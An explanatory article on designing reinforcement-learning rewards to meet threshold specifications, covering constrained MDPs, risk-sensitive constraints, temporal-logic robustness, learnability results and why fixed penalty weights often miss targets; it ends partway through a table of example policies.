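# Designing reward functions to meet specifications instead of maximising a fitness score

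## Background: rewards, fitness functions and specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, and someone has to judge separately whether the trained program's behaviour is any good. They can give the behaviour a single fitness score, where higher is better, or check it against a specification, which is a set of requirements with limits, such as a minimum number of requests per second or a maximum force. Designing a reward function to meet a specification means starting from those limits and working back to a reward.

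### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as a loop between an agent, which is the learner, and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and then receives a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

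CartPole is a simple, standard practice problem in which an agent tries to keep a pole upright on a hinge by moving the cart beneath it along a frictionless track. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation describes a widely used software version. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the pole tips more than 12° from vertical, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or 500 steps have passed. By default, the agent receives a reward of +1 for every step, so the maximum total reward for an episode is 500.

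The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Often the sum is discounted, meaning that a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of one received now. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end: +1 per step forever comes to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Since chance enters both the environment and the policy, training aims at the expected return,

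$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G], \qquad G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \gamma^T R(s_T,a_T),$$

where G is the discounted return of one episode, T is its last step, R is the reward function, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t.

Even CartPole has more than one sensible reward. Gymnasium offers an alternative that gives 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the pole falls or the cart leaves its range. With discounting at 0.99, a failure at step 100 returns about −0.37 and a failure at step 400 about −0.02, so lasting longer still scores higher. Without discounting, every failure returns −1, so an agent that keeps the pole up a little longer each time gets no sign that it is improving until it survives all 500 steps. This reward is far harder to learn from, even though the task and the idea of success are the same.

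### The reward design problem

Sutton and Barto's chapter advises that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess agent should be rewarded for winning and never for capturing pieces, because an agent rewarded for captures may find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. On this view, the best training reward is the measure of success itself.

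Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested that view by pulling the two things apart. In their framework a designer picks a reward function, an agent learns with it, and a separate fitness function scores what happened. The optimal reward is whichever one leads to the highest expected fitness. Their fitness function scores the agent's whole history, learning included, averaged over a range of environments. Later work mostly scores the finished policy instead. Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026), in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, give the compact form, here with L for the learning algorithm and F for the fitness function:

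$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} F(L(r)).$$

The designer searches over rewards, not directly over policies. The designer picks a reward r, the algorithm turns r into a policy L(r), and F is then applied to that policy.

In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each time step at which the agent is not hungry. Thirst does not directly affect fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The team tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced more fitness than the best reward function based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it slightly penalised thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one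 had such a penalty.

The gap was clearer in a second experiment, where food appeared in closed boxes only after the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour could earn fitness before then. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions encouraged agents to open boxes even when there was no food. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes in the first half of their lives and were ready when the food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

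The team could search these toy worlds exhaustively, which nobody can do for a real robot, but the reason for the result applies to real robots too. Q-learning, the algorithm they used, converges to the best policy for its reward if it runs forever, but no agent does. A reward therefore has to both describe success and lead the particular learner to it in the time available. The textbook's warning also still applies, because the thirst penalty helped only within a narrow range. As in the chess example, agents with too strong an incentive pursued the wrong goal, drinking to avoid thirst when they should have been eating.

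Current methods face the same tension. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of systems in which a language model writes the reward code, describes two extremes. A reward may be easy to optimise but encourage the wrong behaviour, or it may match the designer's intent but give too little signal to learn from, as when a robot gets a single "done" flag at the end of a long task. In one reported run, Eureka, one of these systems, produced eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. Each reward was used to train a policy for a million steps, and all eight policies were judged by the same test of success. The best policy pressed the button 89% of the time and the worst never did.

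*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers design reward functions in practice. The engineer characterises the desired behaviour, writes a reward whose best policy should show it, trains an agent, looks at what it does, and usually repeats the process. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so a reward can fail even if its best policy would show the desired behaviour. The engineer therefore needs a reward that leads the particular algorithm being used to a satisfactory policy.

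### Two ways to judge a policy

"Satisfactory" can be defined in more than one way. The formula above assumes that a fitness function F exists and that a higher score is always better. Formally, F: Π → ℝ maps each policy in Π, the set of all policies, to a real number. We can use these numbers to compare any two policies, but F doesn't define a score that is good enough.

The details of the fitness function vary across the research literature, but the goal is still to maximise a number. In *RDA* (2026), the score depends on the instruction as well as the policy, so the same behaviour can score well for one instruction and badly for another. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) keeps the fitness function but assumes that the search for a reward cannot use it.

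A specification is a list of requirements. Each requirement has a metric (something measured on the policy's behaviour), a threshold, and a direction (which side of the threshold is acceptable). A policy meets the specification only if it meets every requirement.

The two CartPole policies below and all their numbers are invented. The metrics resemble those in the CartPole specification from *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (Tandon, Mishra and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the track sits on a crowded bench and the cart should stay within half a unit of the centre.

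| Metric | Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps balanced, on average | at least 425 | 500 | 440 |
| Pole angle, on average | at most 2° | 1.0° | 1.5° |
| Farthest drift from centre | at most 0.5 units | 1.8 units | 0.3 units |

If fitness is the number of steps balanced, policy A scores much higher than policy B because it never drops the pole. It also balances more steadily. However, it lets the cart drift 1.8 units along the track, which is acceptable in the simulator but not on the bench, so A fails the specification. B drops the pole after about 440 steps but meets every requirement, so the specification ranks it above A.

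Steps balanced was a bad fitness function, and one that also subtracted something for drift would be better. If F is steps minus w times the drift, B scores higher than A for any w above 40. But the designer would have had no basis for choosing such a w, because it sets how many steps of balancing one unit of track is worth, and nobody has an opinion about that in advance. The limit of 0.5, by contrast, came from measuring the bench. Tandon and colleagues complain more generally that a good fitness function for a real system can be as hard to write as the reward itself.

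A reward function can also be wrong in ways that stay hidden until somebody watches the resulting behaviour. *Bird's-Eye View* studied policies for simulated humanoid robots and for robots that assist patients. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. This was a small check, since the raters were two of the study's own authors. Simple scripts that made the humanoids hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well as those policies. On a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one policy did well on the benchmark even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A cap on contact force belongs in a specification, but it only helps if someone thinks to include it.

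Specifications are no more expressive than fitness functions, since any specification can be turned into a fitness function that is 1 for policies that meet it and 0 for the rest. Under such a function, a great many policies share the top score, and none of them can gain by improving further. Conversely, any fitness function with a pass mark is a specification with one requirement. For example, Gymnasium lists a "reward threshold" of 475 for CartPole. Casas and colleagues state their problem as a maximisation, but they stop searching as soon as a candidate reward leads to more data per second than a reward written by experts. The two selected rewards passed that mark in a very short training run. In a later, longer test, both averaged slightly below the experts' reward, though by less than the spread between runs.

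### Constrained MDPs and feasible policies

The standard way to put thresholds inside the learning problem is the constrained MDP, or CMDP, which Altman set out in 1999. It keeps the ordinary reward and adds K cost functions C_1, …, C_K. Like the reward, each cost function gives a number at every step, and J_{C_k}(π) is its expected total under policy π, computed just as J_R(π) is. Each total has a threshold d_k. The problem is then

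$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets every threshold, and Π_C is the set of all feasible policies. Roy and colleagues solve problems of this form with Lagrange multipliers, which weight the constraints and are adjusted automatically during training.

The bench example must be adapted to fit this form. "At least 425 steps" is a lower bound, but a CMDP sets upper bounds on costs, so the cost is −1 per step and the threshold is −425 (with no discounting, so that the total counts steps). The pole-angle requirement can use the angle minus 2° as its cost, with a threshold of 0. The drift limit applies to the farthest point the cart reaches, which is a maximum, whereas a CMDP constrains sums. It can be rewritten as a cost of 1 for every step the cart spends more than 0.5 units from the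 centre, with a threshold of 0. Because this cost is never negative, its expected total can be zero only if the cart never goes beyond 0.5 units.

With any looser threshold, a policy can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still exceed the limit in some episodes. Take a problem with a single decision, where the expected cost may not exceed 1. One action earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 2, while the other earns 4 at no cost. A deterministic policy must take the second action to satisfy the constraint, so it earns 4. A policy that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin earns 7 on average at an expected cost of exactly 1, which makes it the best feasible policy. As Roy and colleagues note, a CMDP may therefore need a randomised policy, whereas an ordinary MDP never does. Although the coin-tossing policy satisfies the constraint, half of all episodes under it incur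 a cost of 2, twice the limit.

Solving a CMDP means finding the best policy in Π_C, which we call constrained maximisation. Someone who cares only about meeting the specification can accept any policy in Π_C, which we call pure satisfaction. This is equivalent to a CMDP with a reward of zero everywhere, because every feasible policy is then optimal. Suppose the bench example also includes a Policy C, which balances for 490 steps at an average angle of 1.2° and drifts no farther than 0.4 units. B and C are equally good under pure satisfaction, but C is best under constrained maximisation of steps. If steps are maximised without constraints, A is still best.

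Pure satisfaction gives the designer a clear stopping point, but the designer must accept every policy in the feasible set, including those that barely meet each limit and those that behave strangely in ways the specification doesn't cover. Constrained maximisation uses the reward to choose among feasible policies, so the choice is only as good as the reward. If "steps balanced" is a poor measure of quality, the feasible policy that scores highest on it may be no better than another. Maximising also tends to push a policy right up to its limits wherever exceeding them would earn more reward.

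*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) takes a position between meeting a specification and maximising a score. The designer accepts any policy from an admissible class, but prefers one that performs well under the original reward and wants the new reward to stay close to the original. The paper proves that this problem always has an optimal solution provided that the admissible class is not empty. A list of thresholds can leave the class empty, because there may be no policy that meets every limit even when each limit is reasonable on its own.

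## Writing requirements as measurable thresholds

The bench specification for CartPole was a simplified one. Tandon and colleagues print the full file that they used for CartPole, and they expect the client who wants the policy to supply a file of this kind. It has three entries, each covering one episode of at most 500 steps:

| Metric | Min | Max | Aim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with the pole up, divided by 500 | 0.85 | 1.0 | maximise | 0 |
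| Sum of the pole's deviations from upright, divided by 500 | 0.0 | 0.03 | minimise | 1 |
| Sum of the cart's displacements, divided by 500 | 0.0 | 0.05 | minimise | 2 |

### The parts of a requirement

The metric in the top row is the share of the 500 steps for which the pole stays up. It must be at least 0.85, which is 425 steps. The upper limit of 1.0 has no effect, because no episode can last longer than 500 steps. The aim records which way is better, and the rank orders the metrics by importance, starting from 0. Both are used only to choose among policies that have already passed.

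A requirement also needs a measuring window (the stretch of behaviour the metric covers) and a tolerance (how often the policy may miss the bound). The window here is one episode. The tolerance isn't in the file. Tandon and colleagues score a policy 1 when it violates nothing and 0 otherwise, and they keep it if its average score is above 0.70, so a policy they keep may violate a requirement in nearly three evaluations in ten.

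Dividing the total deviation by 500, rather than by the number of steps the episode lasted, means that a policy can pass the angle requirement by failing quickly. Suppose a policy drops the pole after 40 steps, having let it lean by 0.15 radians (almost 9°) on average. The deviations add up to 6 radians, which comes to 0.012 after division by 500, well inside the limit of 0.03. Dividing by 40 would give 0.15, five times the limit. Only the requirement on episode length rules this policy out.

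A limit on total displacement also does not limit the peak displacement. The bottom row allows 25 units in total. A cart that strays by an average of 0.3 units for 50 steps uses 15 of them, even if it is 0.6 units out at its farthest. On the crowded bench, where the limit is half a unit, this policy could meet the file's requirement and still hit something.

Wording matters too. In the file, the names of the angle and displacement metrics contain "abs", for absolute value, but their descriptions don't mention it. Someone working only from the descriptions might add up signed displacements, and then a cart that swung equally far left and right would score a perfect zero.

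### What "at most 1" can mean

Suppose a robot carries trays of drinks and may spill at most 1 centilitre. In ten trips it spills nothing nine times and 10 centilitres once. Whether it has met the requirement depends on how we read the limit. Let C be the total spill on a trip and d the limit, which here is 1 centilitre.

The constrained MDP puts the limit on the expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

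The mean spill is exactly 1 centilitre, so the robot passes, even though it spilled ten times the limit on one trip in ten. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this reading to its mathematical convenience. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so researchers know a lot about its properties and have algorithms with guarantees for it. It suits quantities where only the long-run total matters, such as money. It may therefore suit the company that pays for the drinks, but it doesn't protect a guest from having all 10 centilitres spilled on them at once.

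A chance constraint limits how often a breach may happen:

$$P(C > d) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here ε is the tolerance. The robot exceeds the limit on 10% of trips, so it passes at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.05. *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in this form, in which a robot must reach a safe location within 30 seconds with a probability of 0.8. The 0.70 rule for CartPole is roughly a chance constraint with ε = 0.3, applied to all three requirements at once, which is stricter than applying it to each separately. If each requirement failed in 15% of episodes, and never in the same ones, each would pass separately, but 45% of episodes would break the specification.

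A chance constraint ignores the size of a breach. If the one bad trip had spilled 1,000 centilitres, the probability would still be 0.1. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes size into account by averaging over the worst episodes only:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u(C)\,du \le d,$$

where q_u(C) is the smallest cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. In words, CVaR is the mean cost in the worst 1 − α of episodes. At α = 0.9 it covers the worst tenth of the robot's trips, which is the one bad trip, so it equals 10 and the robot fails. At α = 0.8 it covers the worst fifth and equals 5, another failure. The robot passes only at α = 0, where CVaR is the ordinary mean. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) constrains CVaR for this reason, since an expected cost doesn't account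 for rare, very bad episodes. Notation varies between papers. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), α is the size of the tail itself, so "α = 10%" there means α = 0.9 here.

Finally, the limit may apply at every step:

$$c_t \le d \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where c_t is the amount spilled at step t. A robot that tips out 10 centilitres in one step fails, but a robot that dribbles half a centilitre at each of 20 steps passes, with the same total. A per-step limit therefore isn't automatically stricter than a limit on the total, and the two usually need different numbers. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes a limit that the total must respect in every episode, with no averaging. The robot fails that one however the spill happened.

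The stricter readings need more evidence. A robot that exceeds its limit on 10% of trips still has about a 35% chance of completing ten trips without a breach. To be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 trips in a row without a breach. An estimate of CVaR at α = 0.9 from ten trips uses only the worst trip.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Totals are a poor way to express timing requirements such as "reach the dock within 30 seconds, and stay off the grass until then". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its simplest formulas compare a changing quantity with a threshold, such as v ≤ 2 for a speed v. "And", "or" and "not" combine formulas, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. G ("globally") means a formula holds at every moment in an interval, F ("eventually") means it holds at some moment in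 the interval, and U ("until") means one formula holds until another does.

An STL formula is either true or false of a given run, but it also has a robustness score, written ρ, which measures by how much. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the basic rules. For an upper bound, robustness is the threshold minus the value, and for a lower bound it is the value minus the threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. The time operators follow the same pattern, as *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets out: "globally" takes the minimum over the interval and "eventually" the maximum. For "speed always below 2", this gives

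$$\rho = \min_t\,(2 - v_t).$$

If the speeds are 1.2, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.4, the margins are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the robustness is 0.1. This is the slack, or the distance by which the run meets the requirement. If the third speed were 2.3, the robustness would be −0.3. A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score guarantees that the run violates it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this property soundness. A score of zero is borderline. For the drift limit on the bench, policy A has a robustness of 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 and policy B has 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

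The minimum also loses information. A run that touches 1.9 once and otherwise stays at 0.5 has the same robustness as a run that stays at 1.9 throughout. Combining requirements makes the score depend on the units as well. Policy B meets its drift limit by 0.2 units and its limit on the average pole angle by 0.5°, so the combined score is 0.2 and drift is the weaker point. In radians, the angle margin is about 0.009, which becomes the combined score and makes the angle the weaker point, although the policy hasn't changed. The units don't affect the sign of the score, but its size means little until the quantities are on a common scale.

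### Inkling, a language for goals

Few engineers want to write temporal logic. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) describes a simpler language that Microsoft built into Inkling, the programming language of its Bonsai platform for industrial control. The user writes each goal as one line with an operator, a name, a measured value and a range. Software translates each line into a temporal formula, in which G_k means "at each of the next k steps", and those steps usually run to the end of the episode.

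| Operator | Intended meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach | get into the range as quickly as possible | F(in range) |
| drive | get into the range and stay there as much as possible | G_k(F(in range)) |
| avoid | keep out of the range | G_k(not in range) |
| minimise | push the value as low as possible | G_k(F(below upper bound)) |
| maximise | push the value as high as possible | G_k(F(above lower bound)) |

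The translation of "drive" as "at every step, the value is in range now or later" is looser than its description. In an episode that ends, it is true whenever the value is in range at the last step. A ball that rolled around the plate all episode and reached the target only at the last step would satisfy it. Zhao and Campos therefore also report the percentage of steps spent in the target range.

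The results for each goal include a success rate and a goal satisfaction rate. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet the goal. The goal satisfaction rate is a number from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. For "avoid", it is the number of steps spent outside the forbidden range divided by the maximum episode length, so a robot that enters the range for one step in 500 has a satisfaction rate of 0.998 but still fails. The overall satisfaction rate is the average across all goals and is useful for tracking training progress. It shouldn't replace the success rate for deciding whether a policy is acceptable, because the average can be high even if the policy misses a safety goal in every episode.

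"Minimise" and "maximise" goals combine a threshold with a score. In one test, a robot had to keep a ball on a plate of radius 11.25 cm and minimise the ball's distance from the centre, with 1.125 cm as the acceptable limit. The policy reached a satisfaction rate of 100% after 90,000 interactions with the environment, and the distance kept shrinking with further training. In a simulated chemical reactor, the limit on the gap between actual and target concentration was 0.25, and training reduced the gap to 0.08. Other tests covered filling a tank without letting it overflow or run dry, and running a factory's logistics below a maximum cost per product. The paper doesn't compare these policies with ones trained on hand-written rewards, so it shows that policies can be trained with such goals but not that they perform better.

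### Why requirements need a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older language with operators similar to STL's, but its formulas describe runs that go on forever, whereas STL intervals end. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write CartPole as "G up" (the pole always stays up) and Mountain Car, where a car has to climb a hill, as "F goal" (the car eventually gets there). The learner should find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. The paper proves that for formulas like these, no algorithm can guarantee a good result from a limited amount of experience.

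An algorithm has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee if, in any environment, it returns a policy within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues showed that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps H. "Up for 500 steps" is finitary, but "always up" is not, because the pole could fall at any later time.

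Their central example has an agent waiting in a state g with two actions. On each try, one action moves it to a good state h with probability p, and the other moves it to a bad state q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. Once it leaves g it can't return, and it doesn't know which action is which. The objective is to reach h eventually. Repeating the right action reaches h with certainty, however small p is, and repeating the wrong one never does. But until the agent has seen at least one move out of g, it can only guess. In N tries, its chance of seeing one is at most

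$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If p is one in a million, the chance of seeing a move out of g in 1,000 tries is about 0.1%. For any number of tries, a small enough p makes this chance as close to zero as we like. Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. At δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. The learner doesn't know p, so it can't know when it has seen enough. Accepting any policy that succeeds at least 80% of the time doesn't help either, because a learner that hasn't seen a move out of g can't choose a policy that succeeds more than 50% of the time in both versions of the environment.

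A deadline removes the obstacle by making very rare events unimportant. If the objective becomes "reach h within 100 steps" and p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the wrong choice barely lowers the chance of success. If p is 0.1, the choice matters a great deal, but the agent will see moves out of g almost at once. Discounting has a similar effect because it gives distant events little weight.

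In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the whole class of "always stay safe" objectives, and noted that the proof also works for "eventually reach". They attribute this to a lack of robustness, in a different sense from STL's. In their example, lowering two transition probabilities from 1 to 1 − δ changes which policy is best, however small δ is, and the new best policy satisfies the requirement with probability zero in the original environment. A learner that estimates the probabilities almost perfectly can therefore still choose a policy that always fails. Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because a small enough error in the probabilities causes only a small loss.

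These are worst-case results, and environments built to defeat a learner may be rare in practice. When Yang and colleagues ran existing LTL algorithms on their example, the number of samples needed for a reliable result rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. But Alur and colleagues note that such algorithms have worked well on practical problems, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Learning can also be guaranteed if the designer knows something about the environment, such as its smallest non-zero transition probability. Many existing methods replace the LTL formula with an approximation that has adjustable settings. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), the approximation matches the original formula only as those settings approach a limit they can never reach.

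For most engineering requirements, adding a deadline is easier. Plain LTL needs a formula with 100 terms to express "true for 100 steps", but other languages are more compact. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), for example, builds goals from "reach" and "avoid" in episodes of limited length. The CartPole file also avoids the problem, because every episode ends by step 500. However, a specification with a deadline doesn't cover anything after it, so a policy that would drop the pole at step 501 passes. A long deadline can also make learning slow, because under the PAC definition, the number of samples can depend on the formula.

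### Choosing the numbers

Some thresholds come from outside the project. A service contract may require 99% of requests to finish within a certain time, which supplies both the bound and the tolerance, or a regulation may cap a machine's speed near people. Tandon and colleagues' specification for Redis, a widely used database, has one such threshold, a mean throughput of at least 9,500 requests per second. Hardware also sets limits. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) limits the torque at each of a four-legged robot's 12 joints to 18 newton-metres because the motors can't deliver more.

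When no outside source provides a threshold, a designer can run an existing controller and use its performance as the threshold, as Casas and colleagues did with the experts' reward. Atasever and colleagues estimate most of their thresholds from recordings of expert controllers.

Sometimes people agree only that a robot should be "slow", without agreeing on a speed limit. Morse and colleagues studied a home-care robot that has to reach a person who wanders at random. Before settling on limits, they compared 540 combinations of ten time limits, six speed limits and nine battery limits. For each combination, software called a model checker computed the highest probability of reaching the person that any controller could achieve. Loosening a limit can never lower this probability, because it only adds to what the robot may do. The designer can therefore find the strictest combinations that still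 allow, say, a 90% chance of success.

Morse and colleagues choose among these limits by scoring each one from 0 to 1 on a desirability curve. On one of their curves, a speed limit below 3 units is highly desirable and a limit of 5 is very undesirable. The curves express the designer's judgement, so the method doesn't produce an objective threshold for "slow", but it does show the trade-offs of each threshold. The method needs a complete model of the environment, and its probabilities assume a perfect controller, so a trained policy may do worse.

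A threshold that is too loose has no effect on the result. The reactor policy ended far inside its limit of 0.25, so a designer who needed 0.1 could not have told from a 100% satisfaction rate whether the policy met that stricter limit. A threshold that is too tight rules out good policies along with bad ones. Designers can check proposed requirements against existing behaviour. Atasever and colleagues drop any that their expert controllers violate more than half the time, although this would also remove a sensible requirement that the experts happened to ignore.

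Moving the threshold doesn't help if the metric is wrong. Atasever and colleagues counted a run as successful if the robot's average forward speed was within 15% of the commanded speed. Two of their policies, both trained without gait requirements, succeeded in 100% of runs at every speed tested. But videos showed the robot bounding even at 0.3 metres per second, with its legs moving rapidly and its body bouncing up and down. A 5% tolerance wouldn't have ruled this out, because a bouncing robot can have exactly the right average speed. The specification needed another metric, such as vertical movement or the pattern of footfalls. They trained other policies with footfall requirements, but the results were mixed. One policy, whose requirements came from the language model GPT-5.5, couldn't keep to the commanded speed at 1.9 metres per second and above, although its counterpart without gait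 requirements had managed every speed.

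## Why fixed weights often fail to meet thresholds

A standard learning algorithm can't use a list of thresholds directly, because it needs a single number at every step. The usual practice is to keep the main reward and subtract a weighted penalty for each requirement:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, C_k(s,a).$$

Here C_k is the cost function for requirement k, and w_k is a weight that the designer fixes before training. Combining several objectives into one reward by a weighted sum is called scalarisation. The formula doesn't include the thresholds, so the designer has to find weights for which the trained policy happens to meet them.

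On the CartPole bench, the score "steps minus w times the drift" ranks policy B above policy A for any w above 40. A policy that never moves the cart but drops the pole after 100 steps scores 100 at any weight, so it overtakes B once w exceeds about 1,133. Training produces a policy that breaks the drift limit if the weight is too low, or one that fails to balance the pole if it is too high. The designer can't tell where the usable range of weights begins or ends without training some policies.

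### Searching for the weights

Roy and colleagues measured how much harder the search for weights gets as requirements are added. Their agent has to reach a goal in a video-game arena, and it gets a reward of 1 for arriving and a small reward for getting closer. It also has to meet up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The team tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps, then evaluated it on 1,000 episodes.

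| Requirements | Training runs | Policies that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so all seven weights met that requirement. Avoiding lava interferes with reaching the goal much more, and most of the 49 agents in the second search either broke a requirement or did badly at the task. Each further requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, so a full search with five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

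Good weights may exist despite the 343 failures. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by a factor of about two on average, and each combination was run only once, so some may have failed by bad luck. An experienced engineer would also search less blindly, which Roy and colleagues accept would help somewhat. The requirements were achievable, since the same team met all three in this arena, along with two more requirements, using a method that adjusts the weights during training, although those agents trained for 10 million steps.

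### A weight sets a trade-off, not a level

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that searching for suitable weights is awkward because a weight determines how much of one quantity the learner will give up for another, whereas the designer wants a particular level. The resulting level depends on everything else in the problem, and the designer can find it only by training.

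One of their examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits and may keep at most 50% of its connections. The network is trained by supervised learning, which minimises a loss, so the penalty is added instead of subtracted. The penalty equals a coefficient c times the share of connections kept. They began with one very small and one large value of c, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

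| Run | Coefficient c | Connections kept | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

They accepted the seventh network because it was within one percentage point of the target, although it was slightly over the limit. This example is weaker than it looks, because the second run already met the limit and accuracy hardly changed between runs. A designer who only wanted a network below 50% could have stopped there. The five later runs were useful only for getting close to 50%, which matters when overshooting has a real downside.

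Overshooting the threshold reduced accuracy in another of their experiments. A classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 1 moved this average by only about 4 points, to 54%. The next value they tried, 2.15, moved it to 75%, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 74%. A classifier trained to hit 70% exactly was 84% accurate. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable coefficient, but the average responded so unevenly to the coefficient that the first 14 results gave little indication of where to search.

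Weights also depend on units and scale. If the designer switches from measuring drift in metres to centimetres, the weight on drift has to shrink by a factor of 100. If the reward for each balanced step doubles, every weight has to double to keep the same trade-off. A drift limit also needs converting when the units change, but that doesn't require training a policy, and doubling the reward doesn't affect the limit.

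### Targets that no weight can reach

Even a perfect search sometimes fails. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example that involves no learning. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at most ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows. For ε = 0.5, this is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87.

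With a fixed penalty, the problem becomes

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \; \cos x + c \sin x.$$

For any c ≥ 0, the graph of this sum bulges upwards between its two ends, so its lowest point is at one end and no coefficient gives π/6. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. If c is 1, both ends are minima.

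In optimisation theory, the coefficient for this problem is the Lagrange multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), which is about 0.58 here. But with c = 0.58, the correct answer has the worst sum in the whole range, about 1.15, compared with 0.58 at π/2.

The same thing can happen with policies. Here are three invented deterministic ones, with a limit of 1 on expected cost:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score with weight w |
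|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 1 | 4 − w |
| Q | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2w |

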